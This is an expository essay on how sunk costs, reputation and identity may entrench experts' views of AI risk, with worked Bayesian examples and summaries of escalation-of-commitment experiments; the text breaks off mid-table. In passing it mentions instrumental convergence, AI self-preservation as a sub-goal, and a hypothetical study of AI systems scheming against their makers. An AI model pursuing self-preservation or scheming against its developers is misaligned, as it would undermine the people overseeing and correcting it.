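# Escalation of commitment and belief perseverance among people long invested in a view of AI risk

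## How a view of AI risk becomes a long-term commitment

Researchers, philosophers and company founders have argued for more than two decades over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Some have defended the same answer for fifteen years or longer. They may know the subject far better than newcomers because they have met most of the objections many times. They may also be less able to give up their view because their careers and reputations now depend on it, and an observer would see steady confidence in either case.

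Confidence is justified if a person's total evidence supports it, however long they have held it, and entrenched if it comes from investment, reputation or identity instead. A person can have some of both kinds, and an entrenched belief can be true.

### The two camps

The alarmed camp consists of people and organizations publicly committed to the view that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. The dismissive camp is publicly committed to the view that this risk is negligible, remote or a distraction. "Dismissive" is meant here as a neutral label. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an extreme estimate from each camp. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a 99 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks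 behind today's systems, puts the chance below 1 percent.

Many informed people belong to neither camp. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts. The philosopher Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), doubts that superintelligence will remake the world within a few years but grants that those who expect this might be right.

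Members of the dismissive camp would disagree with one another about a good deal. Some doubt that AI will become very capable. One of the 111 AI researchers and engineers Field surveyed wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Others, including LeCun, expect very capable machines but think gradual development and countermeasures will keep them manageable. A third group thinks present harms matter more. Another of Field's respondents said the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically.

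People who dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe can still dislike the technology, as the linguist Emily Bender does. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term refers to no coherent set of technologies and has served as a marketing label since the 1950s. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject even the middle position that AI can be used responsibly. A leap in capability ought to sway someone who doubted that AI could achieve it, but it gives a critic of present harms no particular reason to change her mind.

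Nor do ordinary experts sort themselves cleanly. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so roughly a fifth of the sample, at the least, must have agreed with both. (Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the exact shares deserve little weight.)

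Williams reports that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Williams also reports that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Three claims in one package

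Each camp combines three claims about how fast AI capabilities will grow, how dangerous the result will be, and what people should do about it. The alarmed camp usually holds that capabilities will grow fast, the result will be dangerous, and development should slow down. A common dismissive view is that growth will be slower than the alarmed camp says, the risks will be manageable, and development should carry on, though critics of present harms would instead call for tighter rules on today's products. The three claims in each view don't logically depend on one another.

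Someone who holds what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective can accept the first claim without the second. Its adherents expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, then far surpass the most capable humans, and then transform the world very quickly. These predictions concern speed and scale, and they don't include a bad outcome. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many heads of AI companies share this outlook with some of the industry's strongest critics. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organizational change will limit the effects.

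Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to identify the premises on which optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show, and used a set of language models to break each guest's opinions about AI into premises: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. In 7,526 pairs the two conclusions contradicted each other, and for these they used the models to identify root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. On average, about 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values.

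LeCun and Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure. Evidence can narrow these disputes about growth and danger. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on premises that guests had left unstated, which the models filled in. All the material comes from one podcast, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argued as they did. But they warn that disagreements now rooted in forecasts and causal models may harden into conflicts of identity and value.

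Bundling claims about capability, danger and timing also makes the overall view easier to defend. A sceptic who said that machines would never manage some task can respond, once they manage it, that they are still harmless. Someone whose predicted date of disaster passes can respond that the danger is only late. Either response may be correct. But if a person never states the three claims separately, one of them can turn out to be false without anyone noticing, including that person.

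### What people invest

A career built on a view of AI risk involves specialized skills, an income and, in a small field, many of one's friends. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew safety theory well but knew slightly less than their colleagues about ordinary machine learning. One example of that theory is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different final goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Among all the experts in the sample, 63 percent had at most heard of the term. Knowledge of safety theory keeps its market value only while employers believe the risk is real. A professor who has built a laboratory on the premise that current methods cannot produce general intelligence has a similar stake in the opposite view.

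An organization becomes invested in a view of AI risk through its mission, donors and staff. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant. If its funders decided that the risk was negligible, the staff would need other work. But the financial incentives on the alarmed side don't all favor alarm. Stan reports that the next wave of safety money depends on the stock-market listings of AI companies, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI. Such donors grow richer if capabilities advance and investors stay calm, so they have a financial interest in the first alarmed claim, about growth, but no obvious one in the second, about danger.

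Opposition to regulation also has financial backing. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a political fund that started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, and rival funds favouring safety rules had become a major force. The anti-regulation donors have a stake in the third claim, about policy. Their spending does not show that they dismiss the risk, since a person can think AI dangerous and still think a given law useless or harmful.

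Organizations outside the two camps also take on missions. Kapoor and colleagues announced a nonprofit called STABL with four theses that "define our worldview". One is that institutions and habits will hold back the effects of AI. Evidence that AI was overcoming those obstacles would now be awkward for an organization that employs people, as well as for three authors. To their credit, they also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, and that work could produce such evidence.

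People build reputations through books, forecasts and public quarrels, and reputation is probably the hardest of these investments to transfer. Bender and Muldowney publish in a newsletter called *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a title that would be hard to keep if they changed their minds. Forecasts leave a record of a number or a date that can be checked later. Williams recalls that in a 2022 tournament a group of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. Admitting a miss like that is harder for someone who has spent ten years mocking the other side by name than for an anonymous forecaster, because it means conceding to the people they mocked.

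### Four ways to hold on

Psychologists and organizational researchers have named several effects that investment can have on a person. People often mix up the names, which matters because each effect would need different evidence.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. It should not influence what to do next, since it is gone either way. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe a man who insists on sitting through a football game in a blizzard because he has paid twelve dollars for the ticket, and they give the same analysis of someone who stays in a terrible job after training for it for a year. An example in AI risk would be a researcher who has spent eight years on a mathematical theory of how to control a superintelligence. She now thinks another line of work is more promising, but she stays where she is so that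 the eight years will not have been wasted. It would not be a mistake to stay because those years had made her unusually good at the theory, since that skill is still useful.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after signs that it is failing. Suppose an institute builds its public campaign on the message that language models have stopped improving. New models keep improving, and the director doubles the campaign's budget. One possible reason is sunk cost, and another is self-justification, which means defending an earlier choice in order to keep seeing oneself, or being seen, as competent. Arkes and Blumer suggest something close to self-justification when they say that to stop investing is to admit that the earlier money was wasted.

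Belief perseverance is keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has been withdrawn or refuted. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, the main reason is that people who hear a claim work out why it would be true, and that explanation stays in memory independently of the claim. For example, one striking experiment might convince a reader that AI systems scheme against their makers. The experimenters later find a bug and retract the result, but by then the reader has a full explanation of why a trained system would scheme, and it survives the retraction. The explanation might even be a good one, but it is a mistake to hold it with the same credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) as before the retraction.

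Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group that one's identity depends on. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes people who credit or dismiss evidence in patterns that match the prevailing beliefs of their group. For example, an academic whose whole department treats talk of AI catastrophe as industry marketing might search a careful study of dangerous model behaviour until she finds a flaw, but share a thin study of model failures after reading only the abstract. A whole political movement might also be such a group. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI. If so, a left-wing writer who took up the subject might lose standing among friends, although the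 article does not measure this.

Sunk cost and escalation concern action. The researcher in the first example can stay in her post while privately thinking the theory hopeless, and a person can resign from a safety institute without becoming any less worried. Belief perseverance concerns belief, and it requires that the original support has gone, so nobody can diagnose it while that evidence still stands. Identity-protective cognition doesn't require any evidence to be withdrawn, because the bias enters earlier, while the person is still weighing the evidence.

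Belief perseverance and identity-protective cognition need different remedies. Writing out a causal explanation for the opposite claim weakens belief perseverance. Kahan thinks correct information alone will not cure identity-protective cognition, because the problem is what a belief has come to signify about the person who holds it.

In practice, action and belief are hard to separate. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company with a doomed aircraft project. Students told that the company had already spent money on the project rated its chance of success at 41 percent on average, against 34 percent among those told that the project had not yet begun. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism encouraged the spending or followed from the decision to spend.

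### A motive does not refute a belief

Sceptics say that safety researchers make their living from fear of AI, and people worried about AI reply that those who build or fund it have every reason to play down the danger. Both observations can be accurate, but neither shows how dangerous AI is. Some people earn a living by defending the claim that the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent, and others by denying it. If a motive were enough to refute a belief, the claim and its denial would both be false, which is impossible.

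A motive can make a person's word weaker evidence. A listener who hears an expert warn of a danger should multiply her earlier odds that the danger is real by a ratio: the probability that the expert would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that he would give it if it were not. Suppose she starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If the expert would warn with probability 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it is not, the ratio is 3, and his warning should raise her estimate to 25 percent. If he would warn with probability 0.9 either way, the ratio is 1, and she should stay at 10 percent. A completely biased warning is no evidence either way, and the bias does not weaken any argument that the listener can check for herself.

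Williams writes that it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, though it would be nice to do so. Well-informed people outside the AI companies share this outlook, he argues, and it draws support from measured trends that anyone can inspect.

The history of a belief can also contradict the motive that critics assign to it. Many people took jobs in AI safety because they were already worried, so the salary cannot have created the worry, though it may help to preserve it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent their careers building neural networks before becoming prominent for warning about them.

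## When holding on is rational: models of sunk costs, reputation and belief

Economics textbooks teach that only future costs and benefits should count in a decision. Several economists and philosophers argue that it can be sensible to continue a project because of its past. Others defend keeping a belief after reading evidence against it. One of these defences may apply to a person without the other.

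### Staying in a field and believing its thesis

Suppose a researcher has spent eight years in a field that rests on a thesis about AI risk, either that the risk is serious or that it is overblown. Staying is worth 100 to her if the thesis is true and 20 if it is false. Leaving for other work is worth 60 either way. If her credence in the thesis is p, staying has an expected value of 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p. Staying is therefore better than leaving only if p is above 0.5.

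The eight years do not affect this calculation. If they counted as a loss of 30, she would subtract 30 from both options, and the threshold would still be 0.5. If she stayed at a credence of 0.4 purely because of those years, she would be committing the textbook sunk cost fallacy.

Now suppose that leaving would also damage her reputation among her colleagues, which lowers the value of leaving by 16, to 44. Staying is then better at any credence above 0.3. At 0.4, staying is worth 52, so she should stay. This is consistent with the standard rule, since the loss of reputation lies in the future and she can still avoid it.

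Her credence is still 0.4. The 16 points she would lose by leaving have no bearing on whether the thesis is true, so they give her no reason to report more than 0.4. An observer who knows these values can infer from her staying only that her credence is above 0.3. If she would lose 40 points of reputation by leaving, staying would be the better choice at any credence above zero, and the observer could infer almost nothing about her beliefs from her career.

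Donors might not fund a director who candidly gives her institute's founding thesis a 40 percent chance of being true. That would give her a motive to overstate the probability, but it would not make the higher figure more accurate.

### What past effort can reveal

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people can often rationally take account of sunk costs because of information, reputation, or limits on money and time. In the simplest case, limits on money and time, past spending matters only because it changes what a person can still do. A 50-year-old researcher who has used up her savings on one theory may be unable to afford a long retraining, so carrying on may be her best remaining option. A rich 25-year-old with the same beliefs might do better to leave.

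Information is more complicated, because the same history can count both for and against continuing. Suppose our researcher initially thought there was a 50 percent chance her theory could never be completed, and that otherwise she would complete it within ten years, with each year equally likely. After eight years without success, the chance that it can be completed at all has fallen to about 17 percent. But the chance that she will complete it next year has risen from 5 percent to about 8 percent, because if it can be done, only two years are left. Whether she should go on depends on whether that 8 percent chance is worth another year of work, and it would be a mistake to think only that she must be close by now.

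Past spending can also show that somebody once thought a project worthwhile. That might justify a little of the extra optimism Arkes and Blumer found among students who were told that a company had already spent money on its aircraft.

In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) propose that people forget some of their reasons for starting a project and take a large past investment as a sign that those reasons were good. In the basic version of their experiment, subjects were less eager to complete a project if they had already spent a lot on it. When Baliga and Ely limited what subjects could remember, higher past spending made them more eager to finish.

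Someone who became convinced about AI risk in 2010 may likewise have forgotten many of the arguments and still reasonably trust that they were good. But her investment shows only what she thought of the evidence available at the time, not what later evidence supports. The defence is also weaker for people who published their reasons, as many in both camps did, because they can reread them.

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) argue in *Choices without preferences* that sticking with an earlier choice can be a sensible policy for someone who cannot rank her options. They reject the standard assumption that a person facing two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A woman who cannot rank a career in AI safety against one in medicine might leave a good safety job for a hospital job, and later leave that for a worse safety job. Neither move goes against her preferences, but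 she ends up in a job she likes less than her first one. A policy of staying put would have prevented this.

IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) illustrates the value of persistence with the chemist Tu Youyou, who searched through some 2,000 traditional recipes before finding a malaria treatment. But Tu is famous because she succeeded, and business schools don't write about chemists who searched as long and found nothing, so her example doesn't show how often persistence succeeds. The argument from unsettled preferences also stops applying once a person concludes that leaving would be better, because she then has a preference.

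### Acting for the sake of the past

The philosopher Thomas Kelly goes further, arguing in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that a person may reasonably want earlier sacrifices not to have been in vain, and that what she does now can redeem them. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his example of a valuable project that its original workers can no longer finish, so whether their work was in vain depends on those who could take it over.

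In the stay-or-leave example, suppose that redeeming the eight years is worth an extra 20 to the researcher, which she gets only if she stays and the thesis is true. Staying is then worth 120 if the thesis is true, and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4 (leaving reputation aside). So the wish to redeem past work can justify staying at a somewhat lower credence. But it cannot raise the credence, and the less likely the thesis is, the less reason it gives her to stay.

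Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, finds Kelly's idea interesting but doubts that it matters much in practice. He thinks Kelly needs a fuller theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. His counterexample is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear he would not justify his $5 million salary, even though playing him could not redeem the decision to sign him.

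In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen proposes that a past investment is a sunk cost if and only if nothing the person can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for her. For example, a $120 concert ticket is a sunk cost if she has since been given a ticket to a concert she would enjoy more, because sitting through the first concert would not make the purchase a better one.

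Kauppinen contrasts this with Kathy, a biologist who has spent nine years leading a successful campaign against a genetically modified cattle feed. The company that sells the feed offers her an excellent laboratory, but she would have to give up her advocacy, and the company would soon undo what she had achieved. Kauppinen thinks she has a self-interested reason to refuse even if both futures would be equally pleasant. An AI safety campaigner who got an offer from a company that wants to repeal a law she helped to pass would be in much the same position. But in both cases the reason depends on the achievement being real. If Kathy learned that the feed had been harmless all along, she would have much less to protect.

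People can also redeem past work by leaving it. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, argues that a later success redeems an earlier failure only if something connects them in the right way, such as a lesson about the original mistake. In one of Liu's examples, Ding ruins his marriage by refusing to communicate or compromise in quarrels. He works out what went wrong and becomes more conciliatory, which eventually wins him a promotion. By this standard, a researcher could redeem eight years on a failed theory by understanding why it failed and using that knowledge in her next project, so her wish to redeem those years would be a reason to admit the error.

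A less admirable way to do it is to adopt new ends, carefully tailored so that past efforts turn out to have been useful. Marginal Revolution relays the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that people often do this. An institute set up to warn of one danger might conclude that its staff are ideally suited to warning of another. That could be true, but the staff have a motive to believe it.

### Hiding a lost bet

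Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, starts from the puzzle that people feel pressure to honour some sunk costs but not others. Someone who has bought a $100 opera ticket, but on the night would rather stay at home, feels some pressure to go. Someone who has rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no pressure to wear it under a clear sky, even though they too have spent money on something that turned out to be useless to them.

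Doody's explanation is that only the opera-goer can hide the loss, because other people can see the weather but can't see that she no longer wants to go. A person suffers what he calls "diachronic misfortune" when her choices leave her worse off, by her own standards, than other available choices would have. This can happen to a perfectly rational person through bad luck. But people look for partners who reliably succeed, so each person benefits from hiding her failures, and Doody thinks humans have come to desire this concealment for its own sake. For someone with that desire, going to the opera need not be irrational.

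A forecast with a date is like the raincoat, because everyone can see when it has failed. Claims such as "AI doesn't really understand anything" or "we are losing control of this technology" are more like the opera ticket, because it is hard to show that they are wrong. If Doody is right, people should feel more pressure to stand by vague claims than by dated ones. He cites several experiments in which the sunk cost effect shrank once everyone could see that further investment would be worse than never having started, though he calls this evidence scant.

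Doody grants that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone who only wants to make money. It would be equally irrational for someone who only wants her stated views to be accurate. His defence is also, in part, a defence of misleading people, which is more serious when the audience is a government deciding how to regulate AI than when it is one's friends at the opera. He observes that people hide their misfortunes best when they don't know they are doing it, because it is easier to convince others after convincing oneself. But people who have convinced themselves in this way have distorted their own beliefs, and a defence of actions such as going to the opera does not justify that distortion.

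### Two models of reputation

Economists had already studied similar concealment with formal models. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) describe a manager whose employers do not know how good her judgement is. She chooses a project, and later she alone learns that it is doing badly and that switching to another would earn more. But talented managers seldom need to switch, so her employers would treat a switch as a sign that she chose badly. If she cares enough about her reputation, she carries on with the worse project.

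An invented example shows how strong the temptation to stay with a mistaken project can be. Suppose half of all managers are talented and choose the right project 90 percent of the time, while the rest choose it 60 percent of the time. If a switch reveals an error, employers should lower their estimate of the chance that the manager is talented from 50 percent to 20 percent. If every manager who found an error switched, employers could raise their estimate for those who stayed to 60 percent. A manager who has found an error can therefore be judged 60 percent likely to be talented by staying, or 20 percent by switching. Staying becomes weaker evidence of talent as more of these managers stay, and if none ever switched, employers' estimate would remain at 50 percent.

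The manager in this model knows that the project is failing, so she is not deceiving herself. The model also depends on her employers not knowing this. If they could see the same figures, they would already know about her first error, and carrying on would only add a second. Much of the evidence about AI is public, so the model fits best where a person has private information, such as an unpublished experiment that failed or a doubt she has never mentioned to colleagues.

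Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider managers who want to look like fast learners. A manager with good private information should move far from the common starting opinion, then make only small corrections because she is already close to the truth. One with poor information should move less at first and make larger corrections later. Observers see only the moves, not the information, so managers overreact to news early in their careers to look talented and underreact once established for the same reason.

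A simple case shows the reversal, in which a large change in a manager's estimate suggests talent in the first year but a lack of it in the second. Suppose the true value of a project varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each manager gets one noisy reading of it a year. The errors have a variance of 0.25 for a talented manager and 1 for an ordinary one. If both report their estimates honestly, the typical size of the first year's change (its standard deviation) is 0.89 for the talented manager and 0.71 for the ordinary one. In the second year, the figures are 0.30 and 0.41.

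If the model applies to AI risk, we would expect newcomers to overreact to each new system and veterans to underreact. Veterans' small reactions are hard to interpret, however, because an honest expert's reactions also shrink over time, from 0.89 to 0.30 in this case. The case also assumes that the quantity being estimated stays the same. AI systems have changed enormously, and when the facts change, a good learner should start making large revisions again. The incentive also depends on the audience. In a field that admired people for changing their minds in public, an established person would gain less from sticking to their view.

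### Unequal scrutiny of unwelcome studies

The reputation models explain why people might act or speak as if they were more certain than they are, but whether greater certainty is justified depends on the evidence. Long-committed people can be right, to a surprising extent, to scrutinize studies they dislike more closely than studies they like, although this is a common complaint about them.

Suppose a study contradicts a thesis H. Before seeing the result, readers thought the study equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound study would produce this result with probability 0.1 if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. A flawed one would produce it with probability 0.5 either way. The probability of the result is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if H is true, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 if H is false. Every reader should multiply their odds on H by 0.3/0.7, or 3/7.

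A reader who began at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, falls to about 3.9 to 1, or 79 percent. A reader who began at 10 percent falls to about 4.5 percent. The first reader did not expect this result from a sound study, so she should also now think the study 74 percent likely to be flawed, while the second reader should think it only 38 percent likely. If the study had supported H, these last two figures would have been swapped.

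| Credence in H beforehand | After a study contradicting H | After a study supporting H |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% (study 74% likely to be flawed) | 95% (study 38% likely to be flawed) |
| 10% | 4.5% (study 38% likely to be flawed) | 21% (study 74% likely to be flawed) |

A reader with time to check only one study for errors is right to choose one she disagrees with, since she is more likely to find an error there. Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome studies therefore does not, by itself, show that she is entrenched.

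But both readers became less confident in H. If the first reader says that the study is probably flawed and stays at 90 percent, she makes a mistake, because she still gives it a 26 percent chance of being sound. She also can't use the 74 percent chance that it is flawed as a further reason to discount it. The calculation that brought her down to 79 percent already included that chance, and counting it again would leave her at about 85 percent.

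Three independent unwelcome studies should together lower her confidence from 90 percent to about 41 percent. If all three used the same method, so that either all were sound or all were flawed, it should still fall to about 57 percent. Someone who finds a reason to dismiss each study as it arrives, and never considers them together, can stay near 90 percent without noticing anything wrong.

Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that two people who read the same mixed evidence and end up further apart may both be responding reasonably. Each looks harder at the unwelcome study and finds real flaws in it, or other explanations for its result. How far a result supports a hypothesis depends partly on which other explanations the reader knows about, so the two no longer have the same evidence even though they read the same studies. Kelly distinguishes them from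 the dogmatist, who dismisses contrary evidence because she thinks she already knows the answer.

This defence is weaker for readers who know how closely they checked each study. Suppose half of all studies are flawed, and a careful check catches 80 percent of the flawed ones while a quick read catches 20 percent. A study that survives a careful check has a 17 percent chance of being flawed, compared with 44 percent for one that survives only a quick read. A reader who skims a study she welcomes and then treats it as sound is ignoring the fact that she skimmed it. People who have spent fifteen years in a public dispute have usually heard of confirmation bias, so they have little excuse for not allowing for how closely they read.

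### When the same evidence should push people apart

In the example above, both readers moved the same way because they agreed on what the result would mean. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that correct reasoners can move in opposite directions if they hold different beliefs about how the evidence came about. The paper uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of each fact depends on others. In the simulations Jern and his colleagues ran for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), this divergence was relatively common among the models they considered.

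Suppose an AI company publishes an alarming report about one of its own systems. A candid company would publish such a report with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. A company that cared only about marketing would tend to hide a real danger and advertise an imaginary one, so its probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.8. One reader starts out 60 percent confident that the danger is real and 90 percent confident that the company is candid. After reading the report, she should be 81 percent confident that the danger is real. Another reader starts at 40 percent and thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the company is candid. She should fall to 19 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 62. According to an explainer from LMU Munich, the difference in background beliefs can be about which sources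 are reliable rather than about the disputed topic.

This is a fair description of some arguments about AI risk, but if the second reader treats an alarming report as a sign that the danger is imaginary, she must also treat the absence of one as a sign that the danger is real. On the same numbers, if the company had published nothing alarming, her confidence that the danger is real should have risen from 40 percent to about 65 percent. The defence fails for a sceptic who would also have found silence reassuring, and for a worried reader who treats alarming reports as confirmation and reassuring ones as a cover-up. The model also takes the readers' starting opinions of the company as given. If either reader formed hers to fit in with her friends, correct reasoning afterwards would not repair it.

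Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* identifies a further limit. On standard Bayesian assumptions, a person can expect to change her mind but cannot expect, on average, to become more confident, because her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by their probability. The reader at 90 percent in the table meets this condition. She has a 34 percent chance of falling to 79 percent and a 66 percent chance of rising to 95 percent, which average about 90.

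Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. Someone who takes a job at a safety institute, or joins a department where everyone regards talk of catastrophe as marketing, can probably guess whether she will be more or less worried in five years. Dorst argues that on standard assumptions such a predictable shift is irrational, regardless of her background beliefs and the sources she trusts, so models like that of Jern and colleagues cannot show that it is rational. He thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to defend that view. Someone who keeps them should ask what she expects to learn in the job before she takes it and, if she can already name the argument that will persuade her, give it its full weight now.

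## Experiments on sunk costs and escalation

A long career in one camp brings both investment and knowledge, and an outsider cannot tell which of them keeps a person there. Experimenters can separate the two by randomly assigning some people a sunk cost, or responsibility for a decision, and comparing them with others who know the same facts. If the first group persists more, extra knowledge cannot be the reason.

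### Theater tickets and unfinished planes

In the best-known field test, Arkes and Blumer had a university theater's box office sell season tickets to its first 60 customers at the normal price of $15 or at a discounted $13 or $8, in random order. They left out six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Standard economic theory predicts no difference, since everyone held the same tickets.

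The result is weaker than its reputation. Each group had fewer than 20 people, the tests were one-tailed (they counted only differences in the predicted direction), and the effect had disappeared by the second half of the season. Buyers who got a $7 discount also attended about as often as those who got a $2 discount, although a sunk cost effect should have made them attend less often.

Questionnaires produced much larger effects. Students imagined running a company whose radar-evading plane was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the budget on finishing it. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing on the plane and that an employee proposed spending its last $1 million of research money on it, and 10 agreed. The two stories differ in how close the plane is to completion as well as in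 how much the company has spent, so part of the effect may come from people liking to finish things. That part would not carry over to research on AI risk, which has no defined point of completion.

Another of Arkes and Blumer's stories is closer to the position of a researcher who hears of a better method than her own. The owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers him a superior press for $10,000. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When it had gone on a press, only 43 of 81 said they would buy another, although the new one offered the same proportional improvement. Arkes and Blumer think people avoid a good purchase that would make an earlier one look like a waste. The owner's first press works well, so an investment can put people off a better option even when the investment hasn't failed.

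They also draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so someone who has already lost a lot has little to fear from a small extra loss and a lot to gain from a recovery. This would explain an old finding that long shots at a racetrack are most popular in the last race of the day.

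Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. When first asked which trip they would take, 33 of 61 students chose the expensive one. In a later round about a third did, and the share was much the same among economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester. Many people in the AI risk debate have read a good deal about cognitive biases, but that reading may not protect them.

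### How large the effect is on average

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled about a hundred results from studies dating from 1976 to 2013 and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person with a sunk cost would lean further towards the paid-for option than a randomly chosen person without one about 64 percent of the time. The tendency is real, but it doesn't reliably predict what any particular person will do.

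Roth and colleagues separated decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project. The average sunk-cost effect was 0.58 for the first kind and 0.44 for the second, which do not differ significantly. The effect for things already paid for weakened with time since the payment, but the effect for projects was stronger in studies with a long delay between the first investment and the next.

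Older adults were less prone to the sunk cost effect in decisions about tickets. Roth and colleagues found no significant influence of age on decisions about projects, though they had to estimate many of the missing ages. A career spent on AI risk is more like a project than a ticket, so the reassuring findings, that the effect fades with time and weakens with age, come from the less relevant kind of decision. The contrast between ticket and project decisions is weak evidence, since the studies with long delays may have differed from the others in many ways.

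Journals prefer positive results, so the true average is probably lower than the published one. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 more results of zero to bring the average down to 0.2, but that figure doesn't measure how much the published average is inflated. Some tests that didn't use questionnaires found no effect. Roth and colleagues cite a large field experiment in Zambia in which households paid different prices for a water purifier, and those who paid more did not appear to use it more. They also cite a computer game in which players paid to sail to an island and then mostly ignored that cost when deciding whether to keep digging for treasure.

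The sunk cost effect can persist even when the effort and rewards are real. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Most people switched, but 23 percent kept the lottery they had earned. About a third of the effect came from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it.

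### Responsibility for a failing choice

Sunk cost is only one possible cause of escalation. *Cleaning up the big muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, examines many others, including psychological and social ones. The best known is personal responsibility, which the organizational psychologist Barry Staw tested in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976).

Staw asked 240 business students at the University of Illinois to imagine a company in decline. Some decided which of its two divisions, consumer or industrial products, should receive an extra $10 million. The rest read that another financial officer had made that decision. All the students then saw figures for the next five years. In the good-results condition, the division that got the money had recovered while the other had kept declining. In the bad-results condition, the reverse had happened. Finally, each student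 divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

Students who had chosen which division to fund and then seen it do badly gave that division $13.07 million on average, far more than students in any other condition. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that they spent more on the failing division to avoid admitting a mistake.

In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment using Staw's materials with 400 Americans recruited online. They found a very different pattern of results.

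| Who made the first choice, and how it turned out | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
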